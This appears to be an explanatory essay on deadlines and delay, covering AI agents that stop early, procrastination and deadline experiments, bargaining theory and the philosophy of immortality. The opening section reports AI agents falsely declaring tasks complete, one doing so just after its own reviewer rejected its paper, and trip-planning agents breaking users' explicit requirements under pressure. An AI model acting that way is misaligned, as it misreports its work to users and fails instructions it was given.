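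These agents rarely seem to have considered the value of more time. They checked the clock in only 10% of the research runs. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, even when it hadn't improved their score, and most ended by declaring the task complete. To estimate what stopping early had lost them, Zheng and colleagues looked at other runs by the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point but kept going. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on the research tasks and 7.2 on the software tasks.

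Zheng and colleagues treat deciding when an agent should stop as an optimal-stopping problem, like the job seeker's. The value of one more step is the chance of an improvement multiplied by its likely size. They found that a long spell without progress lowers the chance but not the size, which depends on headroom, the gap between the current score and what other runs achieve on the task. In one example, two runs had both gone a tenth of their time limit without improving, and an agent that gave up whenever it got stuck would have abandoned both. The run with a score of 65 went on to gain 22.7 points, while the one with a score of 91 gained only 1.0.

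A program that used headroom to decide when to end each run scored 5 to 6 points higher than the best simpler rules Zheng and colleagues tried, with the same average working time. But the program needs results from other models on the same task, so it is more useful for repeated tests than for new problems.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar failure in two long projects. The agents could check their remaining time, tokens and computing budget at any moment, yet both used less than half of their token budget. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The suggested explanation is that models misjudge how much an AI agent can do in a few hours because they learn from human writing.

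Training that rewards only success might produce the same behaviour, since an agent that believes it has succeeded has nothing more to gain. But such an agent should keep working after a rejection, so this can't be the whole explanation. Discounting or length penalties in training could also make agents stop too soon. The studies of early stopping didn't vary how the models were trained, so they can't distinguish these causes.

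Agents can also stop too late. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on puzzles, searches, programming and running a warehouse, then asked them at each stage how much more of their budget they would need. All five underestimated more often than they overestimated. On tasks that ended in failure, they usually still expected success after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth. Stopping as soon as they judged a task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens they used on failed attempts, but it would have lowered their success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of those judgments were wrong.

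The agents in *AgentTime* usually made the opposite mistake, expecting a task to take longer than it did. The two studies used different models. Lin and colleagues mostly asked for estimates in tokens, partway through a task, whereas Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for estimates in minutes, before the task began, so neither result shows that AI agents in general are optimistic or pessimistic about time.

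There is less evidence on whether a deadline makes agents cut corners. Ma and colleagues found that time limits led GPT-5.1 to reason so briefly that its accuracy fell. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), trip-planning agents broke more of the user's explicit requirements when the task was longer or their tools were unreliable, although their itineraries could still look workable. A deadline might affect agents differently from these pressures.

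## People given deadlines: tasks, vouchers and bargaining

Some AI agents stop work too early. People often make the different mistake of putting off a task that they know is worth doing and intend to do. A deadline can matter to them even when they would otherwise be under no time pressure.

Suppose a woman has to fill in a tax form. It takes 10 points of effort on the day she does it and brings a refund worth 20 points later. She has present bias, so she gives everything that doesn't happen today a weight of 0.6. Filling in the form today is worth 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2 points to her. Planning to do it tomorrow is worth 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 6 points, so she waits. Tomorrow the figures are the same, and she waits again. If the form is due on Friday, she can't put it off any longer when Friday comes. She compares 2 points with nothing and fills it in.

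Without present bias, even slight discounting would make her act at once. At γ = 0.99, completing the form today is worth 0.99 × 20 − 10 = 9.8 points, and completing it tomorrow is worth 9.7.

### When waiting does harm

The woman with the tax form loses nothing by waiting until Friday, since the effort and the refund stay the same. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example where waiting is harmful. A man has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The films get better each week, and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 points to him. He gives any future loss half the weight of a present one.

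He should write the report on the first Saturday and miss the worst film. But missing a film worth 3 points now seems worse to him than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5, so he goes to the cinema. The following week he compares 5 with 4, and the week after that 8 with 6.5, and goes both times. On the last Saturday the deadline forces him to write the report, and he misses the best film, worth 13 points. If the report had been due right after the second Saturday, he would have missed a film worth only 5.

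O'Donoghue and Rabin call this person naive because he always expects to behave better next week. A sophisticated person has the same bias but foresees it. On the second Saturday, she knows that if she waits, she will put off the report again on the third and end up missing the best film, so she writes it that day and misses only the film worth 5.

Without a deadline, this difference matters more. Suppose the tax form has no due date, but each day's delay adds one point to a fee that the woman will pay later. Doing the form k days from now is then worth 0.6 × (10 − k). Doing it today is worth 2 points, so she would accept a delay of six days (worth 2.4) but not seven (worth 1.8). If she is sophisticated, she finishes within a week. If she is naive, each day she expects to do it the next day, and she never does it.

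A little overconfidence can be enough to cause endless delay. Suppose she knows that she is biased but thinks that from tomorrow she will give later events a weight of 0.65. She then expects her future self to accept a delay of five days but not six, so she expects to do the form within six days. That is soon enough for her to wait today, and she reasons the same way every day. If she had thought the weight would be 0.62, she would have finished within a week. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, prove that any overconfidence, however small, leads to endless delay in some situation. They add that in real life deadlines and learning from experience can end the delay, though they suspect that people learn slowly.

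Wanting to do a job well can keep a person from doing it at all. Suppose a naive saver can invest her money in a quick way, which takes 1 point of effort and brings 1 point of benefit a day from then on, or a thorough way, which takes 20 points of effort and brings 5 points a day. If she puts off the quick way until tomorrow, the effort seems 0.4 points lighter, but she loses a day's benefit, which she values at 0.6 points, so she would do it today if it were her only option. If she puts off the thorough way, the effort seems 8 points lighter and she values the lost benefit at only 3, so she waits. When both are available, she plans on the thorough way because it brings far more in the long run, but she keeps putting it off and does neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that people may procrastinate more over important goals than over trivial ones.

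Real people rarely delay every time. Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, therefore let the bias change from day to day. In their example, a student's homework gets twice as hard each day because he is forgetting the lecture. On two days out of three, he feels today's effort three times as strongly as tomorrow's, so he waits. On the other days, he has no bias and does the work.

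If the homework takes 1 point of effort on the first day and the student with the changing bias has ten days to do it, he puts in about 26 points on average. A student who is biased every day waits until the end and puts in 512. With five days, they put in about 5 and 16. The student with the changing bias would usually finish within a few days anyway, so the deadline matters mainly because it cuts short the rare long delays, which would require extreme effort.

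Experiments only partly support these models. *Procrastination and Impatience* measured how people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, then recorded how quickly they finished three tasks. Impatient people were slower, but only at the tasks where delay left them worse off. More than half of those who chose an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later took more than two weeks to cash it. But in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) had people do a task on one of three dates. The sophisticated people did it significantly later than the naive ones, the opposite of what O'Donoghue and Rabin's model predicts.

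### Do spaced deadlines help?

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that deadlines help was Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In its main experiment, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three texts, each containing 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Some had to hand in one text a week, some chose their own deadlines, and some had only a final deadline. The paper reported that students with weekly deadlines found the most errors and those with only a final deadline the fewest. It also reported that executives on a course got higher grades with fixed, evenly spaced deadlines than with deadlines they chose themselves.

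The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, after a failed replication and questions about the data. The journal could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete, and both authors agreed to the retraction, according to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*. Poets&Quants' *Data Colada Accuses Duke's Dan Ariely of Tampering With Data* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the blog Data Colada had concluded that the data were "severely tampered with or fabricated to produce the desired results". In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledges serious anomalies but says he can't explain them from his remaining records. His co-author writes in *Wertenbroch Response to Data Colada Posts 138 139* that the problems invalidate the paper's key findings.

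*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2026) used the same kind of texts and the same three arrangements as the original study, with 40 people in each group and twice the pay. Deadlines had almost no effect on the number of errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. According to the 2024 draft, those with weekly deadlines handed in slightly fewer texts than the others. Only 54 of the 120 participants handed in all three texts. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of the size originally reported, but it could have missed a small one.

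Comparing the two datasets also revealed oddities in the original. People usually estimate time in round numbers, and in the replication 145 of 162 estimates of minutes worked ended in 0 or 5. In the original data only 38 of 180 did, about what random final digits would produce. In the replication, people who found many errors in one text also found many in the others, but the original data hardly showed this pattern.

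People do seem to want deadlines, though. When Hyndman and Bisin let 40 participants set binding deadlines, 37 did so for the first two texts. They could have handed in their work early without a deadline, and setting one meant risking a fine for being late, so a person with no self-control problem would have had little reason to do it.

The same two economists had already found that such deadlines don't always help the people who choose them. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (2019), they offered to pay 278 students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words. Some students had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 per list. A student who missed a deadline got nothing for that list. Many set themselves earlier deadlines, but earlier deadlines didn't increase the number of lists students completed, whether or not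 the students had chosen the deadlines themselves.

Present-biased students put off the work when they had a single list, but did about as well as the others when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman think that having several tasks made them plan their time, so they didn't need the deadlines they set. Deadlines also have a drawback even for someone with perfect self-control, because they stop her from waiting for a free afternoon. Many students were overconfident and started so close to the deadline that they had no time to correct their mistakes. Students who gave up on one list rarely tried the next.

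The tax-form model leaves out this danger because the woman can always finish the form in one day. If she might need two days, a deadline that makes her start on the last day may make her late.

### Vouchers and questionnaires

People also put off things they enjoy. Shu and Gneezy (2010), in *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, gave 64 students vouchers for coffee and cake. Ten of the 32 students whose vouchers expired after three weeks used them, compared with two of the 32 whose vouchers expired after two months. With groups this small, chance alone would produce such a large gap about 2% of the time. People asked to predict the result expected the longer period to lead to more visits. In a similar experiment with cinema vouchers, described in The National, people used 49% of those valid for two weeks and 35% of those valid for six.

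Present bias doesn't explain this in any simple way, because it should make people take pleasures too early. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with the same four films and a person who has a voucher for one of them. If he is naive, he uses it on the third Saturday, because 8 points now seem better than 13 a week later, which he counts at half weight. If he is sophisticated, he expects to give in on the third Saturday, and therefore on the second, so he uses the voucher on the first and sees the worst film.

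But using a voucher also takes effort, such as finding a free afternoon and getting to the café. If on any given day that effort seems larger than the pleasure of the cake, a present-biased person may put off the visit, just as she puts off a tax form.

She may also forget. Suppose that each day there is a 5% chance that she permanently forgets the voucher. If she leaves it until the last day, she has a 70% chance of using a one-week voucher but only a 21% chance of using a one-month voucher. People underestimate this hazard. Someone who knew how forgetful she was would go sooner or set herself a reminder.

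An experiment by Dmitry Taubinsky supports this explanation. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, report that 59% of his participants completed a survey when they had two days and 42% when they had 21 days. Reminders raised these figures to about 74% and 73%, so the advantage of the shorter deadline disappeared.

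### A survey with no closing date

If longer deadlines lead people to put things off and forget, then having no deadline should be worst. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found this in 1992, when they offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire, but Knowles and colleagues found the opposite.

Researchers wrote to 3,276 people from the New Zealand electoral roll and asked them to complete a five-minute online survey. The researchers gave $10 to a charity for each completed survey. A third of the letters allowed about a week, a third about a month, and the rest gave no closing date.

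| Experiment | Shorter deadline | Longer deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, questionnaire | 60% (5 days) | 42% (3 weeks) | 25% |
| Shu and Gneezy, café voucher | 31% (3 weeks) | 6% (2 months) | not tested |
| Taubinsky, survey without reminders | 59% (2 days) | 42% (21 days) | not tested |
| Knowles and colleagues, survey for charity | 6.6% (1 week) | 5.5% (1 month) | 8.3% |

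Taubinsky had predicted this pattern. In his model, people may forget a task for a while but always have some chance of remembering it. A month is long enough for them to put it off and forget it until after the deadline. Without a deadline, they eventually remember and do it.

But the timing of the replies doesn't fit this explanation. Only three of the 89 people without a deadline replied after more than a month, the last of them on day 145. Most of the difference arose at the start. In the first three days, 41 people without a deadline replied, compared with 34 who had a week and only 21 who had a month.

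Knowles and colleagues suggest that the one-month deadline gave people permission to procrastinate. A reader given a month knows she can safely leave the survey until later, while a reader given no date doesn't know how long the offer will last and may think the researchers want an answer now. If so, she risks missing the offer by waiting, which gives her a reason to reply at once. The experiment tested only the effect of having no stated deadline, which is different from knowing that one has unlimited time.

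People without a deadline also did better than those given a week, but for a different reason. The two groups replied at about the same rate for ten days. After that, people without a deadline could still reply, and about one a day did for the rest of the month.

Knowles and colleagues can't say for certain why Tversky and Shafir's students behaved differently. It may be because the students were working for themselves rather than for a charity, or because the New Zealanders had a paper letter that could lie on the table as a reminder. Tversky and Shafir didn't report when the replies came in, so the timing can't be compared.

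The New Zealand result is also weaker than it looks. Only 218 people replied. In a simple comparison of two groups, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between a one-week and a one-month deadline about 30% of the time, and a gap as large as that between one week and no deadline about 13% of the time. Knowles and colleagues report both differences as significant, but they treat the three batches of letters as the independent units, and three is too few for a reliable estimate. The difference between one month and no deadline is more solid, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

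Other experiments with charities have found no effect of deadlines. When Mette Trier Damgaard and Christina Gravert offered to match donations to a Danish charity, people gave about equally often whether they had a few days or 34 days to give. Most donors gave promptly. A deadline can only help people who intend to act and then don't, and there may have been few such people in the experiment.

### Rushed work

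Getting people to finish on time may also make their work worse. American government agencies usually lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the financial year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week. The information technology projects they bought that week received substantially lower quality ratings than those they bought earlier.

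The agencies had good reason to hold money back in case of an emergency. But near the end of the year, any project with some value was better than losing the money. The job seeker with a limited number of offers similarly lowers her standards towards the end. Letting an agency carry unspent money into the next year would remove this pressure to spend, because the agency could then compare a doubtful project with whatever it might buy later.

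### Bargaining when delay is costly

Two people dividing a sum of money also have to decide when to settle. Ariel Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed the case in which they take turns making offers, with no last round. If one refuses an offer, the other has to wait a round for the counteroffer. Both discount by γ per round.

Suppose the person who makes the offer can expect a share x of the money. If the other person refuses, she will make the next offer and get x herself, but one round later, so refusing is worth γx to her now. He therefore has to offer her γx and can keep the rest:

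x = 1 − γx, so x = 1/(1 + γ).

With £100 to divide and γ = 0.9, he offers her £47.37 and keeps £52.63. Although they have unlimited time, she accepts at once, because the £52.63 she could get by waiting a round is worth only £47.37 to her now.

A bargainer gets a larger share by being more patient. If his discount factor is 0.9 and hers is 0.8, he gets £71 when he makes the first offer. If the factors are swapped, he gets only £36. When both have the same discount factor γ, the advantage of going first shrinks as γ rises. He gets £50.25 at γ = 0.99, and the split approaches equality as γ approaches 1.

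At γ = 1 the formula still gives a half, but the argument no longer rules out other divisions. Let M be the largest share that someone making an offer could get in any equilibrium, and m the smallest. He can't get more than 1 − γm, because the other person can get at least m by refusing and waiting a round. He never has to settle for less than 1 − γM, because the other person can't get more than M by waiting. The gap between M and m is therefore at most γ times itself. This forces the gap to be zero if γ is below 1, so that only one division is possible, but allows a gap of any size if γ is 1.

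For example, she could insist on £90 for ever. If he expects that, he gains nothing by refusing, so he may as well accept £10. The same is true with their roles reversed. They also have no reason to settle today rather than in a thousand rounds. So without a cost of delay, the theory predicts neither the terms nor the date of their agreement.

Rubinstein also considered bargainers who pay a fixed amount for every round instead of discounting. If the person making the first offer pays less per round than the other, he gets all the money, because he can hold out more cheaply. As with the Go player, a loss from each delay is enough to make the bargainers hurry.

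### Agreements at the last moment

Giving patient bargainers a deadline makes failure possible but doesn't give them a reason to settle early. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker examined four experiments in which pairs of people had a fixed number of minutes to agree on how to divide a prize. A pair that didn't agree in time got nothing, but there was no other penalty for waiting. In all four experiments, a large share of the agreements came in the last few seconds. Varying the experimental conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

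A bargainer may have a good reason to wait that long. Suppose two people are dividing £100, and one of them can have £40 now. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will give in before the deadline and leave her £60. If he doesn't, she expects an 80% chance of a hurried agreement on £50 each, and otherwise no deal. Waiting is then worth

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 50 = £46,

so she holds out, although she has a 14% chance of ending up with nothing. If the delay made the money shrink by 15%, waiting would be worth about £39 and she would take the £40.

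If both reason like this, both wait, and they may run out of time. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, Emin Karagözoğlu and Martin Kocher (2019) varied how long people had to bargain. The average opening proposals, concessions and agreed shares were much the same with more or less time, but pairs with less time failed to agree significantly more often.

Bargainers can also misjudge whom a deadline hurts. Don Moore (2004), in *Myopic Prediction, Self-Destructive Secrecy, and the Unexpected Benefits of Revealing Final Deadlines in Negotiation*, studied negotiators with a deadline the other side didn't know about. They tended to keep it secret because they expected that revealing it would weaken their position. But those who revealed it got better deals, because the other side then made concessions faster. If one person has to leave at five o'clock, the negotiation ends at five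 for both, and the other person, if unaware of the deadline, may still be holding out then.

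## An immortal person: does endless life remove the reason to act now?

Many bargainers settle only just before the deadline, and some philosophers think death puts the same kind of pressure on everything people do. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl held that if we were immortal, we could "legitimately postpone every action forever". Trisel (2015), in *Does Death Give Meaning to Life?*, takes this to mean that immortals would procrastinate and get nothing done. But "legitimately" suggests the stronger claim that they would have no reason not to postpone.

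Suppose an immortal woman wants to climb a certain mountain once. The climb is worth 50 points to her whenever she does it, and the mountain will always be there. On any given day, she loses nothing by waiting until the next. As with the ever-improving wine, she can justify any single delay but not waiting forever, which would lose her all 50 points. Frankl's claim is easier to defend in a weaker form, that an immortal has no reason to act on any particular day.

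### Scheffler's argument from scarce time

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler goes further in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). Scheffler doubts that an immortal would make decisions at all, in the sense in which we make them. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Our values depend on our having to set priorities, by deciding which things are worth doing, caring about and choosing.
2. We have to set priorities only because we can't do everything.
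3. We can't do everything only because our time is scarce.
4. Our time is scarce only because we will die.
5. An immortal would therefore have no need to set priorities.
6. Without that need, it is doubtful that values would guide her at all.

In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler calls the fear of death reasonable but argues that we must die if we are to remain confident that our activities are worthwhile. He admits that an immortal might still be short of time for some things, but regards the limit set by death as the one that matters most.

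*Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene, 2017) quotes a milder claim that Richard Wollheim made in 1984. He said that an immortal would seldom have to decide whether to do one thing rather than another, only which to do first. Her decision would depend on what the day was good for, so she would take a great interest in weather reports.

### How this differs from tedium

The best-known argument against immortality is about boredom and has little to do with scarce time. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who takes an elixir that keeps her 37 for three hundred years. She becomes so bored that she stops taking it and dies.

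Pereira and Timmerman (2020) reconstruct the argument in *The (un)desirability of immortality*. People go on living because of what Williams calls categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a novel or see their children grow up. Given enough time, Elina will satisfy each of these desires or lose interest in it. She will then either be permanently bored or acquire desires so different that she has no reason now to care about the person who will have them.

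The problem Williams describes begins when a person runs out of projects, while the one Scheffler describes begins as soon as she has endless time, however many projects she has left. Greene points out that a finite life would also risk tedium if it were long enough. According to John Danaher, writing for the think tank IEET, Scheffler questions whether Williams's argument is about immortality at all.

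A reply to Williams may therefore not answer Scheffler. The philosopher John Martin Fischer argues that some pleasures, such as listening to a favourite song, never become boring if they are spaced well apart. Greene adds that an immortal with an ordinary memory would forget most of what she had done, so repetition wouldn't bore her. But if she can have a pleasure again whenever she likes, she has no obvious reason to have it today.

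Tedium gives her no reason to hurry either. If she has only a limited number of worthwhile projects, she should take her time over each, like a Go player with 100 games to play and unlimited time to play them.

### Ferrero's reply

Robert Nozick objected in 1981 that Frankl's argument needs to assume both that a meaningful life requires some limit and that only a limit on time will do. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, accepts something like the first assumption and rejects the second. Ferrero argues that people need limits to deliberate as we do, but that the limit that matters is a scarcity of opportunities.

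Ferrero pictures a life as a route through a garden of forking paths. A person faces structural scarcity when taking one path permanently closes another, and nothing on the paths still open can replace what she would have found on the closed one. Ferrero calls this loss a permanent opportunity cost. It is the loss of a particular experience, achievement or person, whereas the Go player's opportunity cost was a number of points per hour.

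The opposite condition is structural abundance, in which all the options are interchangeable or become available again, mistakes and delays do no lasting harm, and there is time to try everything in any order. The number and quality of the options don't matter. A prisoner with two dull records and forty years to play them has abundance, because playing one never stops her from playing the other. Someone with a thousand excellent options faces scarcity if choosing one of them permanently rules out another.

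The prisoner will die, but she does not need to decide which record matters more. Mortality is therefore not enough to force people to set priorities. It is also not necessary, because an immortal person can have endless time overall but very little time for one particular thing. Scheffler's argument thus fails at its third and fourth steps.

Suppose an immortal woman has a friend who will die tonight. The friend has never told anyone the story of her escape from a war, and offers to tell it today. Hearing it is worth 10 points to the immortal. She had planned to spend the day reading a novel worth 12 points, which will stay in the library.

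| What she does today | Total if she also dies tonight | Total if she lives for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Hears the story | 10 | 22 |
| Reads the novel | 12 | 12 |

If this were her own last day too, she should read the novel. Because she is immortal, she should hear the story today and read the novel tomorrow. Endless life changes which choice is best, but she still has a reason to make it today. Her choice should depend on how much she would lose by putting each one off. The novel is the better of the two, but she can leave it until later because she loses nothing by waiting.

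This choice is easy, since she can have both if she takes them in the right order. Now suppose two friends are dying tonight in different cities, and their stories are worth 10 and 8 points. Whichever friend she visits, she loses the other's story forever, so she has to decide which matters more to her, just as a mortal would.

In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Doctor and the Soul Quotes*, Frankl also describes "situational values", which a person can realise only at a single moment and loses forever if she misses it. An immortal could miss that moment as easily as anyone else, so she couldn't legitimately postpone everything.

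### Could a lost chance come back?

Ferrero's argument doesn't require anyone to die. The friend in these examples could be another immortal who is about to leave on a ship that will never return, or who is starting to forget the story. This answers an objection that a defender of Scheffler might raise, that the friends are mortal and so death is still the source of the scarcity.

A more serious objection is that nothing is lost for ever if time is endless. The philosophers Aaron Smuts and Todd May argue that an immortal would eventually get every possible opportunity, an idea Ferrero traces to a story by Jorge Luis Borges. If they are right, every endless life is a life of abundance, and Scheffler's conclusion follows after all.

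Ferrero replies that endless time can unfold in several ways. Events might run through every combination, repeat the same cycle, or keep moving into new situations without returning to old ones. Whether an immortal gets another chance at a lost opportunity therefore depends on the world she lives in. For example, if the opportunity has a 1% chance of returning in every century, it is practically certain to return eventually. But if the chance is 1% in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance that it ever returns is less than 2%.

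People often hurry because they want to be the first to do something. Smuts also argues that over endless time, everyone will forget who discovered calculus, and someone else can then have the experience of discovering it. Pereira and Timmerman answer that a person may want to be first, not just to believe she is, and only one person can be the first to discover calculus, even if everyone later forgets it.

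Ferrero only conjectures that an endless life with permanent scarcity is conceivable. Such a life might not be worth living, because every available option could be bad. But its conceivability would be enough to answer Scheffler, who thinks the idea of a recognisably human immortal life is confused.

### Does scarcity give a reason to be quick?

It gives the immortal a reason to act before an opportunity closes, but that may not be soon. If she knows her friend will live for exactly a month, she can hear the story on any day of that month and lose nothing, as with any fixed time budget. If instead the friend has a 5% chance of dying each night, each day's delay loses half a point on average. The immortal should then go today, unless she has something better to do that also can't wait.

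Structural scarcity gives her no such reason to read the novel. If every day brings something worth more than 12 points that will be gone by evening, she should never read it. If the days vary, she should save the novel for a day when nothing better is about to disappear. Wollheim was partly right, since an immortal would often be asking what to do first. Frankl was partly right too, because she can justify postponing lasting things, sometimes for ever.

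If fleeting opportunities are common, they also give her a reason to work fast. Reading the novel in a morning instead of a whole day, with the same enjoyment, would leave her the afternoon for something she would otherwise have missed. But if such opportunities come only once in a thousand years, she can work slowly the rest of the time.

Ferrero's definition doesn't distinguish these two lives, because it counts a life as structurally scarce if even one path closes for good. An immortal could therefore face real decisions and still spend nearly all her time without any reason to hurry. The reply to Scheffler works for both lives, but she has a general reason to be quick only if opportunities compete for her time day after day.

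### Pain now, and pleasures that come back

An immortal in pain has another reason to act at once. Trisel imagines one trapped in agony in a wrecked car. Telling her that she has forever would be no comfort, and her rescuers couldn't reasonably put off freeing her. Fischer makes the same point about loneliness in Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014). In both cases, delay adds suffering that can't be undone later, so there is reason to hurry even though no opportunity is closing.

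Endless life can strengthen the reason to act now. Suppose a woman has a toothache that takes away one point of wellbeing a day until a dentist treats it, and the unpleasant treatment takes away 50 points. If she has 30 days to live, she should put up with the ache. If she will live for ever, she should see the dentist, and today is better than tomorrow because she loses a point with each day of delay. For the same reason, a permanent reform in Ramsey's undiscounted economy is worth introducing as early as possible.

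Scheffler considers it a substantial assumption that immortals would feel pleasure and pain at all. Greene answers that this doubt makes sense only if their brains worked very differently from ours. An ageless body and endless time would not by themselves prevent pain, such as a toothache.

Pleasures that she can repeat without limit are harder to judge. Suppose she can hear a concert every evening, each worth one point. She loses nothing by hearing Bach tonight and Mozart tomorrow rather than the reverse. Ferrero concludes that choices among such pleasures don't involve the kind of loss that our decisions do. But if she hears nothing tonight, tomorrow's concert doesn't make up for it, because she could have heard both.

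This loss counts if she compares running totals, but not if she compares long-run averages. If she compares totals, repeatable pleasures give her a reason not to be idle, although this reason doesn't determine which pleasure she should choose.

This leaves projects such as writing a novel, which she could begin in any century and finish with the same satisfaction. Fischer concedes that immortals might find it harder to muster energy for the projects that shape who they are, since people already put these off even though their lives are short.

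But people can care about such things without thinking about death. Trisel quotes Albert Einstein's remark that an "irresistible longing to understand the secrets of nature" was the only motive for his work. Greene quotes Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about learning new skills, though they hardly understand that they will die. Curiosity explains why an immortal would write or study, but it gives her a reason to do it today only if she also minds waiting.

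### Wanting things sooner

Greene thinks an immortal person might well care when things happen to her. People usually want good experiences to come soon and bad ones to come late, and a longer life need not change that. According to Greene, an immortal who did not care what happens more than a thousand years ahead would make decisions within the same limits as someone who expects to live another thousand years.

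The comparison overlooks that the mortal's thousand years run out, while the immortal's thousand-year window moves forward with her. If she cares equally about everything within it, she can keep putting off her mountain, like Hutter's agent with a two-cycle window. She would climb it now only if she preferred sooner to later within the window, and that preference would be enough without the thousand-year limit.

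That preference needs defending. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify caring about when our experiences happen. Greene suggests that a slight preference for the near future may be rational for immortals because it saves them from what Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", in which saving for a bigger treat always seems better than having one. But a slight preference wouldn't stop them from waiting forever for a treat that grew like the doubling wine. Pereira and Timmerman make the safer claim that immortals may keep this bias. That would explain why immortals act, but it wouldn't show that they should.

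In a different reply to Scheffler, *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality* (Oskam and Buben, 2026) uses the philosopher Henri Bergson's account of time as a continuous flow to argue that living involves limits even if life never ends. Nobody can reverse time or do everything at once, and some projects have deadlines. For example, a person can't become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once the contests have stopped.

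The built-in deadlines are examples of Ferrero's scarcity. The flow of time adds less reason to act now, because the immortal climber can't get yesterday back either, but losing it doesn't hurt her as long as the mountain is still there.

Oskam and Buben also argue that missed chances would matter more to immortals, since a mortal's regrets end when she dies. Suppose a woman loses one point of happiness a year because she missed her friend's story. She loses 40 points if she lives another 40 years, and an unlimited number if she lives for ever. But regret usually fades. If hers halves every 20 years, she loses about 22 points over 40 years and about 29 over an endless life. The forgetting that keeps an immortal from getting bored would also spare her most of this extra regret.

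### Someone who doesn't age but can still die

Scheffler's argument assumes that an immortal person never faces a risk of death. Most people who hope to extend life have a weaker form of immortality in mind. In another article for IEET, Danaher observes that people in this debate often talk past one another because they mean different things by an immortal life. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin distinguish true immortality, in which nothing can kill a person, from medical immortality, in which she doesn't age or fall fatally ill but could still die in an accident or be murdered. They argue that a medically immortal person can't assume she will always have another chance, so she has a reason to get on with her projects.

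An immortal person may have very little reason to act now. Suppose a woman who doesn't age has a one in a thousand chance of a fatal accident each year, so she will live for another thousand years on average. If a project is worth 100 points whenever she completes it, putting it off for a century lowers its expected value by about 9.5 points, but putting it off for a day lowers it by less than 0.0003 points. If she is even slightly tired today, she should wait until tomorrow, but she may be slightly tired then too, so she could keep putting the project off.

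If the world keeps getting safer, she may never die. Ferrero calls this contingent immortality, a life that lasts for ever only with continued skill and luck. For example, if her risk of death is one in a thousand this year and falls by 1% every year, she has about a 90% chance of living for ever. Postponing the project for a million years would then lower its expected value by only about 10 of its 100 points. Her reason to hurry comes almost entirely from the risk of dying in the first few centuries.

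The same hazard can also discourage her from acting. Ferrero notes that someone who might live for ever has much more to lose by dying. Suppose that driving to a dying friend's bedside carries a one in a million risk of a fatal crash. For a mortal with 40 years left, this shortens expected life by about 21 minutes. For the ageless woman, who has an average of a thousand years left, it is about nine hours. If she would otherwise live for ever, and values every extra year equally, her expected loss is infinite and the visit could never be worth the risk. Someone who can't die at all doesn't face this risk, so she can set off at once.

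## A patient civilisation in an expanding universe

A civilisation can outlast all of its members, and it may refuse to discount the future because it cares equally about people born in any century. But while it waits, stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, and the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. Even a perfectly patient civilisation may therefore lose something by delaying, and how much it loses depends on what it puts off.

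### Starlight that nobody uses

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates the loss in human lives. Suppose people eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and many of them are minds running on computers powered by stars. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. Each could power about 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support

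10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at a time. If each lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or very roughly 10²⁹ for every second. Bostrom also gives a figure for people who need bodies. With ten billion of them around each star, every second of delay still loses more than ten trillion lives.

The estimate assumes that these lives would be worth living, that each adds value however many others there are, and that it doesn't matter when people live. Bostrom thinks the conclusion could still hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. At 0.5% a year, the pure time preference in the British government's old discount rate, a life 100,000 years away counts for less than 10⁻²¹⁶ of a life today, so even 10³⁸ such lives would count for almost nothing.

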